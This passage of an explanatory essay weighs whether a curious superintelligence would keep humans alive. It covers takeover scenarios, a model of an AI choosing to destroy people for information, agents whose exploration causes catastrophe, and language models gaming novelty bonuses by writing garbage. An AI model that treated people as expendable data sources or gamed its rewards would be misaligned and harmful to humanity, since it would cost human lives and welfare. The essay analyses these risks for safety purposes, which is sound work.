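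| Sophistication | Low | Unknown | Low | Low if the rules are simple |
| Expected future compression progress | None | High while discoveries continue | High while keys keep coming | High while discoveries continue |
| Epiplexity | Almost none | High | At most a few thousand bits | High if too big to calculate in full |

Noise scores at or near the bottom on every measure, but none scores people clearly above a good simulation. Only logical depth and epiplexity give people a high score without giving the encrypting machine one, and both give the simulation a high score too.

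An agent could also build a source to suit its own way of learning. For example, a machine could invent a new language every hour by pairing 10,000 made-up words at random with 10,000 meanings, and then tell stories in it. Learning the vocabulary takes about 118,000 bits. A person making choices at 10 bits per second produces 36,000 bits in an hour, and the agent may never learn to predict many of them. The machine would satisfy an agent that seeks information gain, because the agent would start each hour not knowing the vocabulary, and one that seeks learning progress, because the agent's predictions would keep improving. In theory, epiplexity counts a random vocabulary as noise, but the estimate of epiplexity based on falling prediction errors would count it as structure.

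Musk could reply that he wants an AI to understand the universe, and that puzzles it sets for itself teach it nothing about the universe. This is probably the best answer, but it would require rewarding the agent only for learning about things it hadn't made, which none of these formulas does. Such a rule would be difficult to write, because the agent influences much of what it observes, and a weather simulation it builds can teach it about real weather. Even with that rule, the agent might learn more from the rest of the universe than from people.

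Designers can keep noise from competing with people by rewarding the agent only for what it can learn. This doesn't exclude a source built to be learned from, and a superintelligent AI could build such sources faster than people could come up with anything new.

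## Would an AI that finds humans interesting keep them alive and well?

Curiosity would give an AI a reason to keep people alive only while it could learn more from them than from other uses of the same resources. That could be a long time if people need few resources and are hard to simulate. But curiosity alone gives an AI no reason to keep everyone alive, or to make the survivors happy or free.

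### What scientists do to fruit flies

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander argues against Musk's plan by pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. He suggests that a curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. If it found both interesting, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens.

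An agent that seeks information gain would naturally create a control group. If everyone is well fed, its rival hypotheses about how hunger changes people all predict the same observations, so it can't learn which is right by watching people. Once it had exhausted the historical records, it could learn more by making some people go hungry.

An AI that kept people happy as an experiment might stop once it had seen the result. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes made colonies of extremely happy rats, found out what happened, and gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Schmidhuber also expects AIs to lose interest in people, and writes in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017) that most will be more interested in opportunities in space. The curious agents that watched lifelike spheres lost interest once they could predict what the spheres would do.

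Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. If crude simulations needed fewer resources and were good enough, it would use those, as the video game SimCity reduces its citizens to a few preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise them, run its simulations, lose interest, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

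The details are partly a joke, and Alexander doesn't show that any of these outcomes is likely. Musk's argument works only if there is some reason to expect an AI to find flourishing people the most informative kind. An AI might happen to find them so, but its curiosity isn't a reason to expect it.

### Free and healthy people as a means to an end

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They replace curiosity with symmetry, which sounds less noble and so makes the reasoning easier to judge. Suppose an AI valued symmetry above all else. People are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, so it might seem that the AI would protect them. The argument against this has three steps:

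1. The AI could rearrange the atoms in people and their cities into things that are far more symmetrical.
2. Even if its idea of symmetry somehow favoured human bodies, the people alive today would not be the best examples. It could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones.
3. Letting those people run around freely would not be the cheapest way to keep them. The AI could fit more of them into something like a farm.

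Yudkowsky and Soares think farming shows what happens when someone wants only one thing from an animal. Factory farms keep chickens in terrible conditions because this produces the most eggs for the money, and breeders have produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. Even farmers who treat their cattle better decide which animals may mate. If synthetic beef becomes cheap, there will be far fewer cows. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them.

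The same argument applies to an AI that values truth or fascination. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI could build minds more fascinating than human ones. If it valued people as part of its own history, it could preserve their brains or keep a digital record of where their atoms used to be.

This is a strong argument that free and healthy people are not the best possible source of anything else. It's a weaker argument that the AI would replace them, because that depends on how much the AI would gain. If the gain were tiny, the AI might leave even a modest source of information alone.

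### The best case for keeping people

A space-faring AI would have to give up very little to keep humans alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the share at between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that humanity would spend more than that on all sorts of minor goals.

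Yudkowsky answers that being rich doesn't make anyone generous. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that the Earth receives roughly the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a stranger's project, but he won't unless he wants to. This refutes the idea that people are safe merely because the solar system is large, but not Musk's argument, because a curious AI might want to leave the Earth its sunlight to keep humans alive.

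Whether an AI that finds humans interesting would keep them alive and well depends on how much energy it would give up for each bit of information they produce. The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity's choices come to about 80 billion bits per second. An AI that gave up all that sunlight for people would be spending about 2 million joules per bit. The language-inventing machine, which produces 118,000 bits of new vocabulary an hour, could run on a 50-watt laptop at about 1.5 joules per bit. If all bits are equally valuable, the AI could get more than a million times as much value from the same energy by running such machines instead of keeping people.

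Musk's argument therefore works only if information from humans is special, and there are two good reasons to think it might be. One is that nobody can recover humanity's future once humanity is gone. A scan would record people at one moment, but what they did next would have depended on each other, on the weather and on chance. A simulation could show the AI many possible futures, but not which one would have happened.

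How much this matters depends on what the AI is curious about. If it wants to learn general laws about intelligent life, a million simulated histories may teach it more than one real history. If it wants to know what becomes of the actual human race, it can't replace people with a simulation, but, as Mowshowitz objects, that question is easiest to answer if humanity has no future. Alexander describes a similar failure, in which an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system destroys the solar system so that nothing is left to be uncertain about.

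The other reason is that variety may have diminishing returns. Suppose an AI builds one new kind of robot after another and learns 1% less from each than from the one before. After 1,000 kinds, it would learn only about 0.004% as much from the next as it did from the first. People would then be worth keeping even if the AI learned very little from them, as long as it couldn't learn the same things from the robots.

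Musk's strongest point is probably that an AI would find humans interesting, but this would give it a much stronger reason to preserve humanity than to preserve each individual person. The AI would learn less from each additional person it studied. If each one taught it 1% less than the last, it would have a good reason to keep the first few hundred people and almost no reason to keep the other eight billion.

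### Why an uncertain AI should wait

An AI that doesn't yet know how much people could teach it has an extra reason to keep them. Economists call this reason option value, and the idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain it with a piece of wild land. If the owner develops the land now, it stays developed. If the owner preserves it, they can still develop it later, when they know more about what each choice is worth. The benefit of being able to choose later is

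option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where "preserve" and "develop" stand for the later benefits of each choice, and E is the average over everything the owner might find out. The first term describes an owner who finds out and then chooses. The second describes an owner who chooses now by comparing averages. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the difference is never negative, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

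Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that people will yield 100 units of information in each of two periods, and an 80% chance that they will yield nothing. Replacing them would yield 30 units per period for certain. People would yield only 20 units per period on average, so an AI that went by averages would replace them at once and collect 60 units in total.

If the AI waits for one period, it expects 20 units from people and finds out which kind of source they are. It then keeps them if they yield 100 and replaces them if they yield nothing, so it expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 units in the second period. The total is 64, so waiting is better. The option value is 44 − 30 = 14 units, which is more than the 10 units it gives up in the first period.

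Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Mexico. They put the expected later benefits of developing its habitat at $3.11 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion. Preserving the habitat still has an option value of $0.33 billion, so developing it now makes sense only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

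According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more. An AI might not meet these conditions for long. A superintelligence could quickly become certain about people, or believe that it could recreate them from scans at any time. Option value also gives an AI a reason to wait before replacing people, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep them. In the two-period example, there is an 80% chance that the AI replaces people as soon as it has its answer.

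Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the owner doesn't learn by developing the land, an assumption they call very important. Botanists find out what a plant is good for by studying it, not by building over its habitat. But an AI might learn a great deal about people by dissecting some of them. As long as enough people remained, the AI would keep its options open, so option value wouldn't count against the dissections.

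### A simple model of the choice

We can combine most of these considerations in one inequality. Suppose living people yield *h* units of information per year. If the AI destroys them:

- a simulation can still supply a share *s* of what they would have yielded
- the resources they used yield *a* units per year in their best other use, after paying for the simulation
- the AI gains *K* units at once, for example from scanning brains in a way that destroys them.

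The AI also has a discount rate *r*, so that a unit of information next year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) units now. A steady yield of *x* units per year is then worth *x*/*r* in total, and the AI should keep people if

(1 − *s*)*h* / *r* > *K* + *a* / *r*

The left side is what the AI loses by destroying people, and the right side is what it gains. In the table, *h* is 100 and *K* is 500. These numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

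| Case | *r* | *s* | *a* | Loss from destroying people | Gain from destroying people | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | 10 | 5,000 | 1,500 | Keep |
| Less patient AI | 10% | 50% | 10 | 500 | 600 | Destroy |
| Better simulation | 1% | 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Destroy |
| Better alternative use | 1% | 50% | 50 | 5,000 | 5,500 | Destroy |
| People cost almost nothing | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 5,000 | 501 | Keep |
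| Almost nothing, very impatient AI | 20% | 50% | 0.01 | 250 | 500 | Destroy |
| Almost nothing, perfect simulation | 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 0 | 501 | Destroy |

In the starting case, the answer changes if the discount rate rises above 8%, the simulation can replace more than 85% of what people yield, or the alternative yields more than 45 units a year. The last two rows show that Musk's point about cost isn't enough to protect people. An AI with a perfect simulation would lose nothing by destroying them, so it would do so for even a tiny gain.

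Impatience matters here only because destroying people brings an immediate gain. If the AI could scan brains harmlessly, *K* would be zero, and it would keep people whenever (1 − *s*)*h* was greater than *a*, whatever its discount rate. But an AI could gain from acting quickly in other ways. Redwood Research notes that an AI might be so impatient that it would be unwilling to delay its expansion by a month.

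The model also assumes that people stay equally interesting. If their yield falls over time, the AI can repeat the comparison every year and keep people for as long as (1 − *s*)*h* is greater than *a* + *rK*. In the starting case, the AI keeps people alive for about 120 years if their yield falls by 1% a year, and for about 24 years if it falls by 5%. If keeping people took almost no resources, the 120 years would become about 230. The AI would keep people indefinitely only if they went on producing new things it could learn, at a rate that didn't fall too far.

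An AI unsure of how much people are worth to it would have more reason to keep them, because it could still change its mind later. It would have less reason if keeping them put it in danger. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival to the first. Christiano thinks humanity would most likely die after an AI takeover because of conflict between powerful AIs, since an AI fighting a rival may be unable to risk even a short delay.

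### Alive is not the same as well

The model doesn't measure how people feel. "Keep" means only that the AI goes on receiving their information, and it would do better if it could get the same information using less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the AI supplied only that much, it would use 10 joules per bit of their information instead of 2 million. It would therefore have a strong incentive to house people in something like Yudkowsky and Soares's farm.

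An AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might use even fewer resources to do it. Redwood Research suggests that it could let its industry boil the oceans while people lived in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Running the software might take a trillionth of its resources or less.

The best reply is that people are less interesting in captivity. Suppose free people yield 100 units of interest a year and use resources worth 10, while confined people yield 40 and use resources worth 1. The AI gains 90 units a year from free people and 39 from confined ones, so it should leave them free. The more plentiful its resources are, the more its choice should depend on how interesting people are rather than on what they use. Musk's point about resources therefore helps to explain why an AI might allow people some freedom.

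But the arrangement that yields the most information may not be kind. Wars, famines and epidemics produce behaviour that a contented society doesn't. An AI that wanted to see what people do when left alone would have a reason not to cure their diseases. It would also have a reason to cause some diseases if it wanted to compare different conditions. Alexander also imagines an AI curious about existing people but not about possible ones. It might forbid people to have children, because children would only make its subject more complicated.

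He thinks it would be safer to build an AI that follows orders and then order it to be curious. If it started dissecting people, its owner could tell it to stop. An AI whose overriding goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey.

### When exploring is itself the danger

Even if an AI hadn't judged that it had more to gain by destroying people, it might destroy them just to rule out that possibility. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that explore enough to become asymptotically optimal, from wherever they have ended up, in every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or reach a point where it is inaccessible, meaning roughly that nothing the agent does can bring it about.

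The title refers to the event in which the agent itself is destroyed, but the theorem applies equally to the death of the last human. The proof works like this:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan a certain number of times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. There is a possible environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever.
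3. An agent that never tried again would miss this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment.
4. The agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.
5. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of causing the event each time, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after 500 attempts is less than 1%. It approaches zero as the attempts continue.

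The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It also assumes that the real environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, although Cohen and colleagues say their conclusions hold for all existing agents of this kind even without it. Two of the three agents they discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

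No practical AI has to meet this standard. Cohen and colleagues point out that even the idealised agent AIXI doesn't meet it and may stop exploring. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives nothing now but might give 1 forever from some later date. If the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and it fails, the agent estimates a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

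The theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent might take to try something terrible, which could be longer than the age of the universe. And it applies to agents that seek reward, whereas Musk wants one that seeks understanding. Knowledge-seeking agents do avoid inescapable traps, but the death of humanity would not be a trap for an AI that could go on studying everything else. The "maximally" curious AI Musk wants may be much more dangerous than a moderately curious one, because an agent that tests every possibility can't be relied on to preserve anything.

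Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, Mentee, which leaves exploring to a mentor who could be human. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose what to do. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor. This would give people a useful role only for a time, because the probability that Mentee defers falls to zero.

### What chimpanzee reserves show

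Humans are curious about chimpanzees, whose protected zones Musk mentioned to Patel, and this curiosity helps to protect them. *What animals do not do or fail to find*, a paper on studying animals in the wild, reports that the mere presence of researchers significantly reduces poaching and logging where they work.

Research also does harm. To watch wild apes closely, scientists usually have to get them used to human observers. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* warns that this can expose apes to human diseases, make them easier to hunt and change their behaviour. A combination of human pressures has reduced some of the chimpanzee communities studied this way to small groups. *The what and where of primate field research* describes similar risks to the animals and adds that new conservation rules can shut local people out of forests they depend on for a living.

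Field researchers who want to save chimpanzees therefore have to do more than study them. In *My life with primates*, a scientist who worked in Uganda's Budongo Forest describes a project to remove hunters' snares and give local people other ways to make a living, such as keeping goats. The number of snares fell nearby, but people from villages further away were still setting them, so the project had to expand. The scientist concludes that field projects today need to get involved in conservation as well as study primates.

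Curiosity and concern are easier to tell apart in the laboratory. In *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine says that chimpanzees' closeness to humans makes them uniquely valuable for some research and also demands greater justification for using them. An agent that was only curious would recognize their research value but see no need for the greater justification.

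The Institute of Medicine concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, largely because scientists had developed other methods. A good simulation of humans could likewise make studying real ones unnecessary for an AI. In June 2013, the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would retire nearly 90% of its chimpanzees, according to the campaign website Release Chimps. An AI driven only by curiosity might have kept the chimpanzees while they were useful, but it would have had no reason to provide for their retirement.

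## Do today's language models behave like these curious agents?

Today's language models can sound curious, and they look things up when a task requires it, but developers don't usually reward them for learning about the world. Researchers have added "curiosity" bonuses to the training of some models, but most of these bonuses reward unusual answers, and a model can earn them by writing gibberish unless something prevents it. Language models can also judge what people would find interesting, which helps them avoid noise. They learned to do this from human writing, so we can infer little from this ability about what a machine built to be curious would choose.

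### How developers train language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe three stages of training:

1. The model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to give a high probability to whichever token comes next.
2. It learns to imitate good answers to instructions.
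3. It writes its own answers and receives a reward, for example because people preferred an answer, a maths solution was correct or a piece of code passed its tests.

The first stage trains a predictor to be less surprised, which is only half of what makes an agent curious. The model doesn't seek out surprises, because its developers choose the text it learns from. In the third stage the model acts to get a reward, but the reward is for being correct or pleasing people. A model that its makers call curious therefore need not maximise surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment.

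To show that it values information for its own sake, a language model would have to seek out facts that are of no use to its task. Calling a question fascinating doesn't show this, because the model may write that simply because people do. Searching the web or opening a file doesn't show it either if the model needs a fact to finish its task, as it may.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents, which are language models that can use tools and act repeatedly, "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically". Schmidhuber is one of the authors. While such an agent works, the numbers inside its network stay fixed. Making its answers more random, or having it try many answers, produces more variety without improving its predictions about the world. The paper proposes four tests for curiosity:

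- Before acting, the agent predicts what will happen, so that researchers can score the prediction.
- After making some observations, it predicts new cases better than a copy that didn't make them.
- If two actions are about equally useful for its task, it prefers the more informative one. This preference disappears when researchers remove the curiosity reward.
- Its predictions are still better after researchers clear the text it was working with but leave its stored memory intact.

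The third test separates curiosity from gathering information for a task. Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in any order. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment that would give it the most information. They add that an agent with the most open-ended kind of curiosity should also choose its own questions.

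A few experimental systems come close. In AutoDiscovery, a language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data, which people still choose. The change in its estimate guides the search for further hypotheses. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language and revises them as it acts. Amayuelas and colleagues report that it worked best with a reward for prediction error, the kind that draws agents to noise. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate.

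### Can a model's improving predictions provide the reward?

A language model's predictions improve during a conversation, even though its network stays fixed. If someone explains the rules of an invented game, the model can then use them. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this kind of learning may pass their first two tests. But it doesn't make the model choose actions from which it would learn more, and the improvement is lost once the conversation is longer than the model can read at once.

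Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to use this fast learning to reward a separate agent for exploring. The agent's reward for an observation is how much that observation improves the model's predictions of everything that follows. To measure this, they compare the model's predictions with and without the observation.

The reward can be wrong when one observation affects the next. Suppose a counter goes up or down by one at random, and the model already includes this rule. Watching the counter reveals nothing more about how it works. Given the latest reading, the model's uncertainty about the next one is 1 bit. If the latest reading is hidden, the next could be two higher, two lower or the same as the last visible reading, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the uncertainty is 1.5 bits. Each reading therefore earns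 the agent a reward of half a bit, and it could watch the counter forever.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that a finite number of such predictions can't give a reward that equals information gain in every environment of this kind. But if an action doesn't change the situation for the next one, as in a series of separate experiments, the reward approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer. Studies of people rarely meet this condition, because asking someone a question can change how they answer the next one.

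### Curiosity bonuses for unusual answers

Most curiosity bonuses for language models are simpler. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, reward a model for being surprised by its own answer while it learns to solve maths problems:

total reward = *r* + ω × min(|*r*| / κ, α*B*)

Here *r* is the reward for a right or wrong answer, and *B* is the average surprise per token, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The numbers ω, κ and α set the strength of the bonus. The limit |*r*|/κ keeps the bonus smaller than the main reward. If the reward for a wrong answer is −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1, even the most surprising wrong answer scores about −0.67 after the bonus.

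Dai and colleagues added the limit partly because the model might otherwise write surprising but bad answers to earn the bonus. Averaged over many answers, *B* is roughly the entropy of the model's own choices, which is highest when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that maximum would be about 17 bits per token. A model rewarded only for *B* would therefore do best by writing random tokens, and it could get stuck on this noise without needing a television.

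With the limit, the bonus raised a small model's average score on four sets of maths problems. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 48.2% with ordinary training and 50.6% with the bonus. Dai and colleagues had to reduce the bonus during training to get this gain. When they left it at full strength throughout, the average was 48.2%, the same as with ordinary training.

The bonus makes the model less confident in its wrong answers and more likely to repeat unusual right ones. This is useful, but Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonus measures the model's own output, not the world. A model could earn it on every problem without observing anything new.

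Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found the gibberish problem in practice. They applied RND, the novelty reward that drew agents to noise in the grid experiment, to a language model's internal summary of its answer. When every answer could earn the bonus, training became unstable because the model could increase its reward by "generating novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only for correct answers.

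Even then, adding the bonus directly to training slightly lowered the model's maths scores compared with ordinary training. It also made the model worse at tests of general knowledge and other skills than it was before training. Punjwani and Goldblum avoided this by training two models. An "explorer" receives the novelty bonus, and a "student" learns only from the explorer's correct answers, after a filter removes any that are too long or repetitive. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over five sets of maths problems.

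| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary reward for correct answers | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary reward plus novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Separate explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Separate explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Novelty helped find solutions, as long as something else determined which to keep. This is little evidence that an AI could safely have curiosity as its overriding goal. The student, the model people would use, never receives a curiosity reward.

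Other researchers define novelty differently. Yang and colleagues list methods that reward improbable tokens, unfamiliar lines of reasoning or uncertainty, and warn that a model can inflate its score on the token-based methods by writing incoherent text. They found no study comparing all these methods on the same test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a small bonus for "usefulness" inspired by Schmidhuber's theory of compression, alongside one for diversity. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses prediction error to steer a model away from unfamiliar answers rather than toward them.

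The method in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to that of the curious agents in the mazes. It penalises an agent for observations that don't add to its knowledge of its surroundings, so the agent can't earn the reward just by writing something odd.

### Borrowing a human sense of interest

A designer can also ask a language model what is interesting instead of using a formula. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) did this to choose training tasks for another agent. An agent guided by learning progress can keep learning trivial variations of the same thing, such as new ways to arrange the silverware, and *OMNI* was meant to prevent this.

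Their main test used Crafter, the game about gathering resources and making tools. The researchers chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The program first used a measure of learning progress to set how often the agent should practise each task. It then used the language model GPT-3 to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do, and made the agent practise those classed as boring a thousand times less often.

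| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

(The agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time.)

GPT-3's judgements worked almost as well as ideal ones supplied by the researchers. In a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, the newer GPT-4 invented the tasks itself, and the agent again learned more than one guided by learning progress alone. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a language model to judge whether each new task is still interesting compared with the most similar earlier ones.

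None of the distractions in Crafter was noise, but a language model would probably reject noise too. People rarely describe television static as gripping, so a model that predicts human writing is unlikely to describe it that way. A model might also find the machine that encrypts zeros uninteresting. It could recognise that one random key is much like another, just as GPT-3 recognised that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting six.

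This judgement comes from the training data. If the same network had learned from authors who loved static, it would recommend static. The data would also make it rate people highly, since novels, news and gossip are mostly about people. A language model's answer would therefore probably match Musk's view that humanity is more interesting than Mars. But that answer would mainly reflect what people think of themselves, so we couldn't use it to predict what a superintelligence with its own measure of interest would prefer.

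### What models do with free time

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle it wrote a note to itself for the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't browse the web or run code. The runs fell into three groups.

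| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent on experiments on itself | Runs spent on philosophy about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

In one run, o3 studied how ants leave scent trails, invented an algorithm with "negative" scents that warn of danger, and wrote a program to test it. In another, Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design.

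The operator was the only person available and almost the only source of new observations, so an agent that seeks information gain would have had good reason to ask the operator many questions. Grok 4, made by the company that Musk founded to build a curious AI, sent two messages per run. This is weak evidence, because each model had only three runs and the operator's replies were brief. The instructions also described the models as "designed for continuous exploration", so they explored partly because they were asked to. Newer models have replaced all six and might behave differently.

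Models given a task often ignore surprising discoveries. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) tested agents in environments that contained ready-made solutions to their tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they read in over 90% of attempts that a command would return the complete solution, but they used that command in fewer than 7%.

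Some agents may have ignored the solution because using it looked like cheating. But Engländer found that the agents' tools, how much computing they could use and their training data all affected how often they investigated. The settings that made agents most curious in this sense also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Even with the best combination of settings, agents in most trials ignored the solutions they found.

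### Would rewarding curiosity make Grok curious?

Musk has said he wants Grok to be curious. In remarks quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he presents curiosity as an alternative to programming morality into an AI, because "you have to ask whose morality". But this doesn't show how xAI would train a curious AI, and xAI doesn't seem to have published a reward for Grok that measures information gain, learning progress or anything similar.

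Training a model to be truthful wouldn't be enough to make it curious. Rewarding correct answers teaches a model to be right about the questions it is given, but gives it no reason to look for new ones. A model could answer every question about human history correctly without being interested in what people do next.

Scott Alexander argues that xAI couldn't reliably make an AI curious even if it tried. Suppose its developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious and punish it whenever it doesn't. The AI then uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. Many different goals would produce this behaviour, so the developers can't tell which one the AI has learned.

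In one of Alexander's examples, an AI learns to value complexity as information theory measures it. It prefers people to moon rocks, so it behaves well in training. But random noise is even more complex by that measure, so the AI replaces people with noise once it is powerful enough. Alexander calls this scenario exaggerated, but he suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some equivalent of noise, something people would find very boring but the AI would find irresistible.

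He also thinks curiosity would be harder to test than obedience. Companies already use order-following AIs for everyday work, so they can find and fix problems before the AIs become superintelligent. It is less clear what everyday work a maximally curious AI would do.

The best reply is that a language model has already learned from human writing what people mean by "interesting", as GPT-3's judgements in Crafter suggest. If developers reward curious behaviour, the model may adopt this familiar idea more easily than an unfamiliar measure of complexity. Alexander makes a similar point about morality, calling language models "a surprisingly good match" for an AI that is told to be moral in the sense used in human literature.

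Human data probably makes some goals more likely than others. But a model can know what people find interesting without caring about it, and further training can shift it away from human taste. The models in Punjwani and Goldblum's experiment had also learned from vast amounts of human writing, and a poorly designed novelty bonus still rewarded them for garbage. Human data is therefore most likely to help when the reward fits both a human idea of what is interesting and a stranger one, and it helps much less when the stranger idea earns more reward.
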